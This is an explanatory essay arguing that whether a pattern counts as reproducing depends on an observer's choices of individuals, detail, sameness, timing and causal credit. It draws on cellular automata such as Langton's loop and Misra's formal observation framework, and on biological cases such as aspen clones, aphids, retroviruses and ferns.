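# Observer-relativity of self-reproduction: how the choice of description decides what counts as a copy

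## What it means to say that a pattern reproduced

A pattern reproduces itself when it produces more patterns of its own kind. Living cells do this, and so do some computer programs and some patterns in cellular automata, the grids of simple interacting cells that the mathematician John von Neumann used to study self-reproduction. An observer must decide what counts as one pattern, and how similar a later pattern must be to an earlier one to count as its copy, before reporting that a pattern has reproduced. Self-reproduction is observer-relative in the sense that this report depends on those decisions.

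A rod-shaped bacterium feeds, lengthens, duplicates its chromosome and pinches in two across the middle. Someone watching through a microscope will say that there was one bacterium and there are now two. But the two daughter cells hold different numbers of most proteins, their molecules sit in different places, one may be slightly longer, and neither matches the parent as it was at any moment before the division. An observer who tracked every molecule would see no second instance of anything, only some billions of molecules in one arrangement and, later, more molecules in another.

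The chromosomes are no exception, since each daughter's DNA has one old strand and one new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) reports that the biologist Richard Dawkins faced the same difficulty with genes. A gene as a physical body loses half its substance at each replication, and on his view the information in its structure is what endures. In effect, he describes the gene at a higher level, as a sequence rather than as particular molecules. A biologist who never made this kind of change in description could not say that anything had reproduced.

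### States, patterns and coarse-grainings

A state is a full specification of a system at one time, and the dynamics is the rule that takes each state to the next. Three lamps in a row, each on (1) or off (0), have eight possible states, from 000 to 111. If the rule is that every lamp switches at each tick, the dynamics takes 010 to 101 and back again. A pattern is an arrangement of states in some region, regardless of which matter or cells carry it. The pattern "on, off" occupies the first two lamps in 101 and the last two in 010.

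A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of finitely many states, all updated together by one local rule. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, give the formal version. The cells are the points of a d-dimensional grid, S is the finite set of states, and a list of offsets n₁, …, nₖ says which cells count as a cell's neighbours (the cell itself may be among them). If c(v) is the present state of cell v, its next state is

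F(c)(v) = f(c(v + n₁), …, c(v + nₖ)),

where f is the local rule. Most work on self-reproduction also assumes a quiescent state, a state in which a cell stays as long as its whole neighbourhood is in it too. Quiescent cells play the part of empty space.

In one very simple automaton, the cells form a line and each is 0 or 1. A 1 stays a 1, and a 0 becomes a 1 if either neighbour is a 1. A single 1 on a line of 0s then grows into a solid block of 1s, two cells longer at every step. This is usually called spreading activation.

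A coarse-graining maps many detailed states to one less detailed state. If an observer of the three lamps records only how many are on, the eight states fall into four classes, and 100, 010 and 001 become indistinguishable. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, treat every measurement of limited precision as a coarse-graining, which puts states that give the same reading into the same class. Two measurements may divide the states identically. For an ideal gas with a constant number of molecules, pressure and volume pick out the same classes as temperature and entropy. In other cases, each measurement separates states that the other groups together. Counting the lit lamps separates 000 from 101 but groups 010 with 100, while looking only at the middle lamp does the reverse. The report "two bacteria" also comes from a coarse-graining, one that puts an astronomical number of molecular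 states into a single class.

### Moore's criterion

In 1962 Edward F. Moore proposed a test for self-reproduction in cellular automata. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, state it as follows. Let C be a configuration, meaning here a finite figure, with quiescent cells all round it in an infinite space. C replicates itself if

for every N ≥ 1 there is a time t_N at which at least N copies of C exist.

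The time may depend on N, so the copies can accumulate arbitrarily slowly, and none of them has to last. The criterion rules out a figure that makes six copies and then stops for good. It would also rule out every actual bacterium, since in a finite world the food runs out at some N. *Self-Replication, Evolvability and Asynchronicity in Stochastic Worlds* (Nehaniv, 2005) gives a version that suits real cases better, requiring only that a configuration be able to produce some given number n of offspring.

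On a grid, a copy of C has the same cell states in the same relative positions, somewhere else. Applying this definition requires choosing which cells belong to C. For spreading activation, the table gives counts for two choices in the same history: the bare cell "1" and the cell with its empty border, "010".

| Step | Row | Copies of "1" | Copies of "010" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 1 | 1 |
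| 1 | 000111000 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 001111100 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 011111110 | 7 | 0 |

After t steps there are 2t + 1 copies of the bare cell, so it passes Moore's test, but the cell with its empty border fails at the first step. Cotler and colleagues require only that the pattern appear in enough disjoint regions, and they give a single black cell growing without limit on a white background as a trivial case that meets the criterion. Sayama and Nehaniv remark that spreading activation technically violates the criterion, because the later cells have no quiescent cells around them. Both describe the automaton correctly, but they differ over whether the empty border is part of the pattern being copied.

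Cotler and colleagues object that Moore's criterion is too strict as well as too loose. They consider it too strict because it excludes copies that are rotated or otherwise transformed, and patterns that can replicate only against a richer background than empty space. Jason Lohn and James Reggia's definition, which Nehaniv quotes, admits rotated copies but also requires that the structure have more than one active cell, change its shape during the process, and at some point have an offspring isolated from it. Requiring exact copies is also a problem, because Darwinian evolution needs offspring that vary. Sayama and Nehaniv therefore use "self-replication" for exact copying and "self-reproduction" for cases where offspring can inherit variations.

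Whether a pattern counts as having reproduced also depends on when the observer looks. Christopher Langton's loop, a figure of 86 cells in an eight-state automaton, produces its first offspring after 151 steps, and researchers generally accept that it reproduces. Yet Nehaniv points out that in such models two copies of the original configuration are rarely present at the same time, and certainly not when the first offspring appears. Parent and offspring are at different stages of a life cycle. An observer who required two identical figures at step 151 would have to conclude that the loop had not yet reproduced.

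### Von Neumann's scheme

Moore's criterion counts results regardless of how they come about. In the 1940s, von Neumann had instead started by asking what logical organisation would be enough for a machine to reproduce itself. Arthur Burks, who had edited and completed von Neumann's manuscript on the subject, sets out the answer in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (1969).

The machine M contains a constructor, which can read the description of any machine in a large class from a tape and build that machine. It also contains a copier for tapes. When the tape holds M's own description, the constructor builds a second M. The copier then copies the description onto a new tape, and M attaches this tape to the second M and starts it. At the start there was one M with a description of M, and at the end there are two. M uses the description twice, once as instructions to carry out and once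 as marks to copy without interpreting them. Nehaniv notes that von Neumann had the idea of this double use before Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953.

Von Neumann first imagined his self-reproducing machine floating on a lake among loose switches, girders and cutting tools, and later moved it to a two-dimensional cellular automaton with 29 states per cell. There the constructor extends an arm across the grid to set the states of distant cells. Cotler and colleagues report estimates of 50,000 to 200,000 cells for the complete design.

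Burks points out that if any area of the grid may count as an automaton, a single cell in state "one" reproduces itself trivially by spreading to its neighbours. To demand complexity, he requires a self-reproducing automaton to also be a Turing machine, that is, a general-purpose computer. This rules out the spreading cell, but a pattern might meet the requirement with parts that play no role in its copying. Sayama and Nehaniv make this criticism of later, computationally powerful versions of Langton's loop, where the added computing capacity is inessential. The requirement also restricts which patterns qualify without defining what counts as a copy of them.

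### Five choices

The bacterium and the grid figures call for the same decisions from whoever describes them.

1. Someone has to pick out the individuals. Moore's criterion does so by means of empty space, and Sayama and Nehaniv call this a "proxy" for an individual. The proxy is of little use where living things touch or interpenetrate, as an animal and its gut bacteria do.

2. The level of detail is the coarse-graining through which the observer looks. Molecule by molecule, the bacterium never has a double. At the opposite extreme, with all patterns in a single class, everything is a copy of everything else.

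3. A sameness relation is the rule by which two patterns count as instances of one kind. Fixing the level of detail need not fix this rule. Draw an L-shaped figure of three cells, then draw it again with a quarter turn: every cell is in plain view, and it is still open whether the second figure is a copy of the first. A rule that permits measured differences also needs a tolerance, the largest difference at which two patterns still count as the same.

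4. Which times should the observer compare? A newly divided bacterium is more like its parent at the parent's own birth than like its parent just before division. Nehaniv describes a proposal of his with Kerstin Dautenhahn on which offspring that have yet to grow up are still offspring, even if they and the parent are never at the same stage together.

5. Finally there is the division of work between the pattern and its surroundings, on which the "self" in self-reproduction depends. A page on a photocopier gets copied, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the photocopier does all the work; genes, for their part, replicate only with the help of complicated molecular machinery. Cotler and colleagues see something similar in self-copying computer programs, where the interpreter or virtual machine supplies most of the constructor, and some automata have rules that copy any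 figure whatever. Tim Taylor's scale, which Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe, makes this a matter of degree: the procedure for reproduction may lie more in the configuration itself or more in the physical laws of its world.

Read strictly, Moore's criterion fixes four of these choices. Its individuals are figures with an empty border, its level of detail is the single cell, sameness is exact identity apart from position, and all N copies must exist at the same instant. It leaves the fifth choice open, because it does not require C to have played any part in the copies' appearance. Misra's framework, by contrast, makes the observer's choices an explicit part of the definition.

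### Three things "observer-relative" can mean

Suppose someone concludes from all this that self-reproduction is observer-relative. That could express any of three claims:

(a) the verdict depends on the choices, but is a plain fact once someone has fixed them;

(b) no choice is privileged over the others;

(c) there is no fact at all about whether the pattern reproduced.

Claim (a) needs examples in which a single history yields different verdicts under different choices, but a definite verdict under each. Spreading activation is a small example, since anyone who counts occurrences of "010" at step 3 will get zero. Boltzmann's entropy, which measures how many detailed states share the system's present coarse description, is a parallel in physics. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) accepts that different physicists may choose different variables and different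 scales of coarse-graining. It denies that this makes the entropy subjective, because the quantity is an objective answer to a question that happens to interest human beings. Shalizi and Moore object that, on the purely subjective view, an ice cube would melt when its observer became ignorant enough. Likewise, turning down the magnification does not make a bacterium divide. It changes the count of individuals but not the chemistry.

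Claim (a) leaves open whether (b) is true. Both hold for speed, which depends on a frame of reference, because no inertial frame is privileged in physics. The number of words in an inscription also depends on a choice, namely where the reader divides it, but dividing it into the words of its language is plainly better than dividing it after every third letter. Supporting (b) would require comparing descriptions and finding that none is better than the rest at, for example, prediction or explanation. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) states that there is no reason to regard every mathematically possible partition of the detailed states as physically meaningful, which counts against the most permissive form of (b). However, Shalizi and Moore point out that thermodynamics and hydrodynamics describe many of the same systems at different levels, and that experiments support both.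 This is a reason to doubt that one level is uniquely correct, but not a reason to think that all levels are equally good.

Claim (c) needs a different kind of evidence. Someone who says there is no fact may mean only that there is none apart from the choices, which repeats (a). To support (c), one would have to show that the question stays open even after every choice has been made precisely. Vague choices do leave some cases without an answer. Nehaniv wrote in 2005 that studies of artificial self-reproduction still had no adequate formal definition of "individual" or of "member of the same species", and a verdict that rests on undefined terms may well be indeterminate in borderline cases. But people can supply the missing definitions. Being unable to find the answer doesn't establish (c) either. Moore's criterion has to hold for every N, so only a proof could confirm it, not a finite run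 of a simulation, yet for a given figure and rule it either holds or fails.

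## The observer's choices written into a formal definition

One of the definitions that Nehaniv found missing in 2005 was that of an "individual". He and Kerstin Dautenhahn had pointed out in 1998 that this is hard to define because the things that reproduce keep changing. A Langton loop, for example, alters its cells while it builds its offspring, so no single pattern can represent the loop throughout. *Towards a Framework for Observing Artificial Evolutionary Systems* (Misra, 2009) reports that the two considered identifying entities that change over time a deep-rooted problem for formal definitions of self-reproduction. They added that without observers it is hard to decide whether a case of artificial self-replication is lifelike. According to Sayama and Nehaniv, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn suggested extending Moore's criterion to inexact copies by measuring how closely configurations match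 across space and time.

Misra's framework instead leaves the identification to the observer, but requires the observer to write it down. *Towards a Framework for Observing Artificial Life Forms*, an earlier version by Henz and Misra, explains why. Researchers in artificial life usually rely on their readers' intuition about what the organisms in a simulation are, much as a biologist running a breeding experiment rarely stops to define an organism. This makes their results ambiguous and prevents anyone from programming a computer to search systematically for lifelike behaviour.

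### What the observer supplies

The framework starts from a record of a system. Σ is the set of states that the observer records, and T is the set of runs, each a sequence of those states in order of time. An observation process is a computable procedure that turns the record into seven things:

(Σ, T) → (E, F, Υ, D, δ_mut, δ_rep, C).

The procedure has to be computable so that it contains only steps that someone could program, which excludes claims that nobody could verify.

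E is the set of entities, and F gives the state in which each of them appears. Misra illustrates this with a toy chemistry whose molecules are strings of 0s and 1s. One of its states contains the strings 00101, 00101, 10101, 010, 0100 and 10100. An observer who takes every string as an entity, and tags the two identical ones to tell them apart, sees six entities. Another observer, who groups strings that share their first three digits, sees three entities in the same state: the two copies of 00101, the pair 10101 and 10100, and the pair 010 and 0100. Both choices are acceptable, because the framework requires only that an observation process find the same entities whenever the same state recurs.

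The grouping also affects what can count as a birth. Henz and Misra define the second observer's entities as pairs of strings. If one more string beginning with 001 appeared, the first observer would have a seventh entity, but the second would have no new entity because the extra string would be unpaired.

Υ is the list of characteristics on which the observer compares entities, and D is a distance measure that returns the difference between any two entities. For strings of equal length, D can write a 1 at each position where they differ and a 0 elsewhere, so that D(001, 101) = 100. D can also be the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which the strings differ and is 1 here. The characteristics may include behaviour as well as structure, but D must be decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes with an answer. Misra (2018), in *Computational Complexity of Observing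 Evolution in Artificial-Life Forms*, points out that whether two entities behave equivalently may be undecidable. This is the case for computer programs in general, so an observer cannot always use identical behaviour as the test of whether two programs are the same.

The observer then sets two bounds. The first, δ_mut, is the most an individual can change from one state to the next and still be recognised by the observer as the same individual. The second, δ_rep, is the most a child can differ from its parent. δ_rep also separates parents from ingredients. In the reaction A + B → 2A′ + G, where A′ is a slightly altered A, the observer can call A the parent and B an ingredient if A′ is within δ_rep of A but not of B.

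Finally, C is observed causality, the set of pairs in which the observer takes the first entity to have given rise to the second. The observer doesn't need to know the system's rules, and Henz and Misra describe the observer as "free to claim causality", subject to certain axioms.

### Lines of descent

The recognition relation, R, connects an entity in one state with the same individual in the immediately following state. It never merges two entities into one, and the difference between the entities it connects must be within δ_mut. A separate axiom for observed causality, C, distinguishes births from changes in an existing individual. If C contains the pair (e, e′), then e′ must appear in the state immediately after e, and R must not connect e′ with any entity in the earlier state.

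Let Δ be the set of pairs whose difference lies within δ_rep, and let a raised plus sign mean "connected by one or more steps". Then

AncestorOf = ((C ∪ R)⁺ ∩ Δ)⁺.

Suppose a frog lays an egg, which gives a C link. The egg turns into a tadpole and the tadpole into a young frog through a series of small changes, each an R link. The chain (C ∪ R)⁺ connects the old frog to the egg, the tadpole and the young frog. The egg looks nothing like the old frog, so the intersection with Δ removes that pair, but the pair of frogs remains. The observer can therefore wait until the offspring has grown up before comparing it with its parent, and can compare it with the parent at an earlier stage.

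The outer plus sign extends descent over multiple generations. With a limit of one differing digit per step, 00101 can be an ancestor of 01111 by way of 00111, although the first and last strings differ in two digits. Parent is the set of ancestor pairs with no other ancestor in between. The axiom of reproduction requires Parent to be non-empty in at least one run.

A single birth is therefore enough, whereas Moore's criterion requires an unlimited number of copies. A separate fecundity axiom covers populations and requires every generation to have some later generation of descendants at least as large. The definition also covers chemical cycles in which A becomes A₁, A₁ becomes A₂, and the last step yields several molecules of something close to A, even if none of the intermediates resembles A.

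Taken literally, however, the 2009 definition counts an unchanging thing as reproducing. R connects an unchanging pebble to itself a moment later. The difference between the two states is zero, which is within any bound, so the earlier pebble is an ancestor of the later one and Parent is not empty. The 2018 version adds a clause that removes from Δ any pair that R connects. But R connects only successive states, so the pebble now and the pebble two moments later still satisfy the definition of AncestorOf. Requiring at least one C link in every chain would exclude these cases.

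### One event and three observers

Suppose one state of the string chemistry contains 00101, and the next contains 00101 and a new string, 00111. Three observers all recognise 00101 as the same individual in both states and put the pair (00101, 00111) into C. They differ only in how much of each string they read and how many digits they allow to differ between parent and child.

| Digits read | Differing digits | Differences allowed | Verdict on 00111 |
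|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 | 0 | New arrival |
| All five | 1 | 1 | Mutant child of 00101 |
| First three | 0 | 0 | Exact copy of 00101 |

An observer who tolerates no differing digits must say that 00101 produced 00111 but is not its parent. One who allows a differing digit reports a birth with a mutation. One who reads only the first three digits reports a birth without a mutation, because both strings begin with 001.

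The position of a difference can also matter. If D compares digit by digit, a bound can allow errors only at even positions. Then 00111 counts as a child of 00101 because it differs at the fourth digit, but 00100 does not because it differs at the fifth, even though both are at Hamming distance 1 from 00101.

All three observers are right about which strings are present, and each could work out the other two's answers. Once the entities, the distance and the bound are fixed, any of them can calculate whether the pair belongs to Parent.

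The observers could agree about causality only because the old string stayed. Suppose instead that 00101 disappears just as 00111 appears. An observer who allows one digit of change within a life can recognise a single string that has mutated. The causality axiom then rules out a C link, and no birth has taken place. An observer who allows no change within a life, but one digit between parent and child, can report that a parent died and left a mutant child. Both accounts have one string before and one after. Misra wants the framework to cover reproduction without population growth, and here the bounds alone decide whether it occurred. They also decide which causal claims the observer may make, so C itself depends on them.

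### Bounds that are too wide or too narrow

There are 32 strings of five binary digits. If the observer allows no differences, only 00101 itself can be a child of 00101. Allowing up to one differing digit admits 6 strings, allowing up to two admits 16, and allowing up to five admits all 32, including 11010, which differs from 00101 in every digit.

Misra warns that if δ_rep is very small, hardly any new entity is close enough to an earlier one to have a parent, so new entities seem to arise from nothing. If δ_mut is very small, the observer loses track of individuals, because each change ends one entity and begins another. If the bounds are very large, the observer no longer registers variation and so cannot establish natural selection.

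The axiom on heritable variation, however, uses the distance D and not the bounds, so a careful observer would still record small differences. Variation disappears when the observer treats everything within the bound as one kind, as in the 2018 version's example of an observer who takes several different entities to be identical. The formal effect of a wide δ_rep is instead to change which entities count as parents. If the observer has linked every input of A + B → 2A′ + G to every output, B becomes a second parent of A′, and the by-product G becomes a child of A.

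Misra concludes that observers should define the bounds optimally, but leaves open what the bounds should be optimal for. Someone tracing family trees and someone looking for natural selection might reasonably set them differently.

### Langton's loop and an artificial chemistry

To apply the framework to Langton's loop, Misra treats any connected set of non-quiescent cells as an entity. The observer records the entity's shape and its pivot, the position of its top left corner. D gives two digits, one for shape and one for pivot, each 0 for a match and 1 for a difference. Setting δ_mut to [1, 0] lets an individual change shape freely as long as its pivot stays the same. Setting δ_rep to [0, 1] requires a child to have exactly its parent's shape but allows it to be anywhere. One entity causes another if the second appears in the next state with a different pivot and its rows and columns fall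 strictly within those of the first. This condition is meant to pick out the moment when a child breaks off from its parent.

From step 0 to step 126, the observer follows one changing individual. At step 127 the figure splits. The piece with the original pivot is still the parent, the other piece is a new individual, the child, and C links the two. Both keep changing until step 151, when the child has the shape the parent had at step 0. That pair satisfies δ_rep, so the loop has reproduced.

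The result depends on every part of the set-up. If δ_mut were [0, 0], the chain would break as soon as the loop changed. If the observer kept the original bounds but took snapshots only at steps 0 and 151, there would be no causal link, because the child at step 151 has as many rows and columns as the parent had at step 0 and so cannot fit strictly inside the parent's.

Identifying individuals by a fixed corner works for Langton's loops, which stay in place, but it would not work for the self-replicating figures that Lohn and Reggia evolved by computer. Sayama and Nehaniv report that these figures unexpectedly moved, so Misra's observer would have to count each one as a new individual every time its corner shifted.

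Langton's loops satisfy the axioms of reproduction and fecundity, but an observer cannot find heredity or natural selection among them, because any change to a loop destroys its ability to reproduce. Hiroki Sayama's evoloops, a variant published in 1999, come in different sizes that reproduce at different rates. Misra says that to observe their evolution, one must change D to measure differences in size and arrangement, and also relax δ_rep. An observer who kept the original bound would not accept a loop of a new size as offspring, and would miss the variation that the evoloops' evolution depends on.

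The other case study is Algorithmic Chemistry, or AlChemy, a simulation by Walter Fontana whose molecules are expressions in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions. When two expressions collide, the program applies one to the other and adds the result to the population. The expression λx.x returns its input, so applying it to a copy of itself produces another copy. Misra's observer treats each expression as an entity and requires a child to be the same expression as its parent, apart from the names of variables, so λx.x and λy.y count as the same. The observer also counts both colliding expressions as causes of the result.

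Let B be λx.x and let A be λx₁.λx₂.x₂, which returns B whatever it receives. When B receives A, it returns A. The new A has two causes, the old A and B, but only the old A is similar enough to be its parent, even though B did the copying. The Parent relation does not record how much each contributed, a question that Adams and Lipson's graded measure addresses.

An observer could also describe a collision as a mutation, in which one expression changes into the result, but Misra notes that it is hard to decide which of the two colliding expressions has changed. The framework does not apply to some of the chemistry's best-known products. When experimenters filter out the reactions in which expressions copy themselves, the soup can settle into a self-maintaining set of expressions, where reactions between other members produce each member. Misra accepts this as a limit of the framework, which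 covers only reproduction and evolution.

### False positives

Because observers define the entities and the causal links, they can report evolution where there is none. Misra calls this the problem of false positives, and gives the example of an observer who ignores some entities early in a run and brings them in later to establish a line of descent. In the string chemistry, suppose that 10101 has been present alongside 00101 from the start. The observer leaves 10101 out until the tenth state, then lists it and claims that 00101 gave rise to it. The two strings differ in one digit, so with a bound of one, 10101 counts as a mutant child of 00101. The claim satisfies the causality axiom because nothing the observer listed in the ninth state is the same individual as 10101. The rule about identical states does not exclude the claim either, as long as something else in the soup has changed.

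Misra's 2009 remedy is a second observer who recorded the ignored entities all along. If the second observer cannot establish the same line of descent, the first one's conclusion is illegitimate. The 2018 version adds an axiom of non-ignorance, which applies only when one state contains everything in another state and more besides. If the observer picks out an entity in the larger state whose parts were all present in the smaller one, the observer must list it there too. If one unrelated string disappeared and a different one appeared between the ninth and tenth states, neither state would contain the other, so the axiom would not apply and comparing the two would not expose the trick.

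Neither rule tests causal claims. In the study of Langton's loop, the definition of C uses only rows, columns and pivots. A small figure drifting inside a large hollow ring, for example, lies within the ring's rows and columns, and its pivot changes whenever its corner moves, so the definition repeatedly counts the ring as its cause, although the two never touch. Misra acknowledges that observed causality may not agree with the underlying dynamics. The framework can make this mistake because it works without knowledge of a system's rules. To catch it, someone would have to examine those rules or intervene, for instance by removing the ring and seeing whether the small figure carries on as before.

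Misra's warning also counts against reading the framework as a case for unlimited relativism. Misra defines a false positive as a claim that a model has a property it actually lacks, which presupposes a fact that the observer can get wrong. For causal links, the dynamics can supply such a fact. It is harder to say what would supply one for the bounds. The axioms allow a tolerance of zero digits or one, and they allow an observer to read only three of the five digits. All three observers of 00111 have to state their choices, so anyone can check their reasoning, but nothing in the framework shows which of them chose well. A reason to prefer one would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from how well each description predicts what the strings do next.

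## Where one individual ends and another begins

In Misra's framework, the observer first lists the entities and then asks which of them had offspring. Biologists must make the same kind of list for real organisms, but they disagree about what to list for many plants and some animals. A wood of quaking aspens, for instance, may consist of hundreds or thousands of trunks grown from one root system. Gorelick (2012) asks whether such a clone is one individual or many, and warns that population biology is open to criticism if it has no systematic way to separate individuals and generations.

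The plant ecologist John Harper introduced terms for two ways of counting individual plants in 1977. A genet, or genetic individual, is everything that has grown from one fertilised egg. A ramet is a single physical unit of a genet, such as one aspen trunk or one strawberry plant at the end of a runner. A stand of aspen can therefore contain one genet and a thousand ramets. A biologist counting an aspen's offspring must still decide whether to include new trunks.

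### Growth or reproduction

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) sets out the reasoning for counting genets. An oak's branches grow from one trunk, and nobody counts them as separate trees. Aspen trunks are also connected, but underground, and whether the connection is visible should not affect the count. A violet's runners are thinner and break more easily, but they produce new plants in the same way. André Ariew and Richard Lewontin conclude that if a tree is an individual, so is the whole collection of a violet's ramets.

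The ecologist Daniel Janzen had already taken this further in *What Are Dandelions and Aphids?* (1977). Dandelions can set seed without fertilisation, so that a seedling has its mother's genotype. Janzen treated all the dandelions that descend in this way from one fertilised egg as a single "evolutionary individual". In effect, it is a very large tree that grows no trunk, major branches or perennial roots, and its seeds are parts that move around. Aphids bear daughters without mating for some of the year, and by the same principle he counted the birth of such a daughter as growth.

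Suppose one aphid hatches from a fertilised egg in spring. It bears five daughters without mating, and these bear 25 more between them. Ladybirds eat 21 of the 31 aphids. In autumn the ten survivors bear 20 daughters that reproduce sexually. These mate with males from another clone and lay 40 eggs.

| Event | Counting each aphid | Counting the clone |
|---|---|---|
| The first 30 daughters | 30 births | Growth from 1 part to 31 |
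| The ladybirds' attack | 21 deaths | Loss of 21 parts, no deaths |
| The 20 sexual daughters | 20 births | More growth |
| The 40 eggs | 20 mothers with two offspring each | One mother with 40 offspring |

The choice also affects which clone seems to be doing better. If a neighbouring clone had only 12 aphids in midsummer but went on to lay 60 eggs, someone counting aphids in midsummer would put the first clone ahead by 31 to 12. Someone counting clones would say neither had reproduced yet, and in autumn would put the second ahead by 60 offspring to 40.

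Godfrey-Smith objects that the principle behind Janzen's count does not work in general. If a new individual must differ genetically from its parent, then bacteria and viruses reproduce only when they mutate, yet both clearly evolve by natural selection. Identical human twins would also be one individual growing in two places. Someone could restrict the principle to many-celled organisms, where growth and reproduction are harder to tell apart, but then it would no longer explain what reproduction is.

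No clone is genetically uniform. Godfrey-Smith estimates that a human cell acquires about 1.8 point mutations (changes to single letters of its DNA) each time it divides. At that rate, two cells in the same body whose lines separated 40 divisions ago would differ at about 144 places. Distant parts of an aspen clone may have been diverging for thousands of years. An observer who demanded exact genetic identity and could read every letter would count almost every cell as a separate individual, rather than counting the whole clone or each trunk as one.

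In practice, biologists compare a limited number of genetic markers. According to *Rapid changes in clonal lines* (2003), a clonal genotype may depend largely on how many markers they use and of what type. Loxdale (2008) used such markers to re-examine Janzen's view of aphids in *Was Dan Janzen (1977) right about aphid clones being a ‘super-organism’*. Whether a clone counts as one large aphid, as Janzen held, therefore depends on the level of genetic detail chosen as well as on what is taken to be an individual.

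Two observers can agree on the number of individuals but disagree about which they are. Marmosets usually bear twins from two separate fertilised eggs, and the embryos exchange cells in the womb, so each newborn is a mixture of both genotypes. An observer counting bodies and one counting genets would both find two, but each genet is spread across both bodies. Pinot meunier grapevines are also genetic mixtures, distinguished from Pinot noir by a mutation in the outermost of three cell layers. Growers have propagated them for hundreds of years by cuttings that carry all three layers, so an outer-layer cell in a French vine is more closely related to outer-layer cells in New Zealand than to cells in the next layer of the same plant.

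### Matter, development and borderline cases

The philosopher James Griesemer looks at how a new individual arises instead of comparing genotypes. Godfrey-Smith quotes his definition of reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". Material overlap means that the offspring is made partly of matter from the parent. Developmental capacity means that the offspring can change during its life until it can itself reproduce. An aphid's daughter and a strawberry plant grown from a runner meet both requirements without needing a new genotype.

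However, Griesemer's definition excludes retroviruses such as HIV. An infected cell copies the virus's genes into its own DNA, and later makes the RNA and protein coats of new virus particles. Barring accidental recycling, a new particle contains no matter from the old one. Godfrey-Smith argues that this counts against requiring material overlap, since retroviruses reliably pass on small variations and are among the clearest examples of Darwinian evolution. The requirement would also exclude von Neumann's machine on its lake, which builds a second machine entirely from loose parts.

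Godfrey-Smith's own account is permissive and treats reproduction as a matter of degree along several dimensions. It requires that we can tell who came from whom, and roughly where one individual ends and another begins. The individuals may be genetically identical and may stay physically attached. Strawberry ramets can therefore evolve by natural selection if they vary, differ in how many further ramets they produce, and pass on their distinctive traits. Anyone who prefers to call this a "reproduction-like" process has to accept that such processes are enough for evolution.

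| Case | New genotype required | Griesemer | Godfrey-Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry plant from a runner | Growth | Reproduction | Enough like reproduction for evolution |
| Bacterium dividing without mutation | Growth | Reproduction | Reproduction |
| Retrovirus copied without mutation | Not reproduction | Not reproduction | Reproduction |
| Prion | Not reproduction | Not reproduction | Very doubtful |

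A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same type misfold. The "parent" changes only the shape of its "offspring", which already existed and had the same amino acid sequence. The boundary between reproducing and altering something else is therefore unclear, much like the boundary between reproduction and growth in the aspen.

Whether a group reproduces is also a matter of degree. A lichen is an association of fungi and algae that can release particles containing both partners, and Godfrey-Smith finds it natural to say that the lichen itself reproduces, in addition to its members. Some gobies, which are small fish, each share a burrow with a shrimp, and he thinks it a stretch to say that the pair reproduces. When a herd of buffalo grows and splits, an observer can report a new herd or only more buffalo. Someone who insists that there are only more buffalo has to explain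 why a new human being is not merely more cells in a particular arrangement.

### A stick and a crystal

Break a stick in two and there are two sticks. This fits an algebraic scheme that Kauffman (2015), in *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction*, uses for the copying of DNA. Let O stand for a stick's left end and O* for its right end, so that the stick is P = OO*. If O*O = 1, inserting O*O anywhere makes no difference to the result, and

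P = OO* = O(O*O)O* = (OO*)(OO*) = PP.

For DNA, O and O* are the two strands, and the inserted pair represents the matching strands that the cell's environment supplies. For the stick, the inserted pair represents the two new ends at the break. Kauffman points out that the algebra has no direction of change, so P = PP describes gluing two sticks together just as well as breaking one in two.

Whether breaking a stick in half counts as reproduction depends on whether its length is part of what makes it that kind of stick. Ten rounds of halving turn a one-metre stick into 1,024 pieces, each about a millimetre long. A bacterium also divides its material between its offspring, but they feed and grow back to full size. Breaking the stick fully meets Griesemer's requirement of material overlap, since each half consists entirely of material from the old stick, but it fails his requirement of development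 because the halves don't grow.

Breaking the stick increased the number of sticks without adding any wood. A growing crystal, by contrast, gains material with the same pattern but remains a single crystal. Adams and Lipson (2009), in *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena*, compare it with a growing baby. A crystal repeats one structure throughout, so a larger crystal contains more instances of it. If a cubic crystal grows from 10 repeating units along each edge to 20, the number of units rises from 1,000 to 8,000. A baby is not made of smaller babies, so its growth adds very little of the baby's pattern.

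Adams and Lipson require the observer to keep to one object of interest. They ask, "As an X grows, how much more X-pattern is there?", and X has to be the same thing both times. If X is a baby, there is hardly any increase as it grows. The baby does make many more copies of its DNA, but those count as an increase only if X is the DNA, and then it is the DNA that has multiplied. In their account, the observer must choose X according to purpose. An observer interested in separate offspring would not count a crystal's new units, whereas one interested in the spread of a pattern would.

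### When to look

Some organisms take two generations to produce anything that looks like them. A typical fern releases spores, and each spore grows into a small, flat, often heart-shaped plant. This plant produces sex cells, and a fertilised egg grows into a fern of the familiar shape. Ferns therefore appear to produce ferns only when we compare every second generation, because each generation looks different from the one before it.

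The same problem arises in cellular automata over much shorter cycles. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three neighbours are live, and a live cell stays live if two or three are. Its best-known moving figure, the glider, has five live cells. The table gives the three rows of the glider's 3 × 3 frame at each step, with 1 for a live cell.

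| Step | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010 | 001 | 111 |
| 1 | 101 | 011 | 010 |
| 2 | 001 | 101 | 011 |
| 3 | 100 | 011 | 110 |
| 4 | 010 | 001 | 111 |

At step 4 the glider regains its original shape, one cell further along a diagonal. An observer looking for that shape at steps 1, 2 and 3 will not find it, although one who accepts mirror images will find it at step 2. If the observer calls the whole cycle of four figures "the glider", there is exactly one glider at every step.

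Whether the glider has moved or reproduced depends on how the observer traces an individual through the steps between 0 and 4. Most people would say that it has moved, not reproduced. But only one of the five cells live at step 4 was also live at step 0, so an observer who saw only those two steps could report that one figure had disappeared and left an exact copy beside it. No matter passes from cell to cell, so the observer cannot identify the individual by tracking what it is made of.

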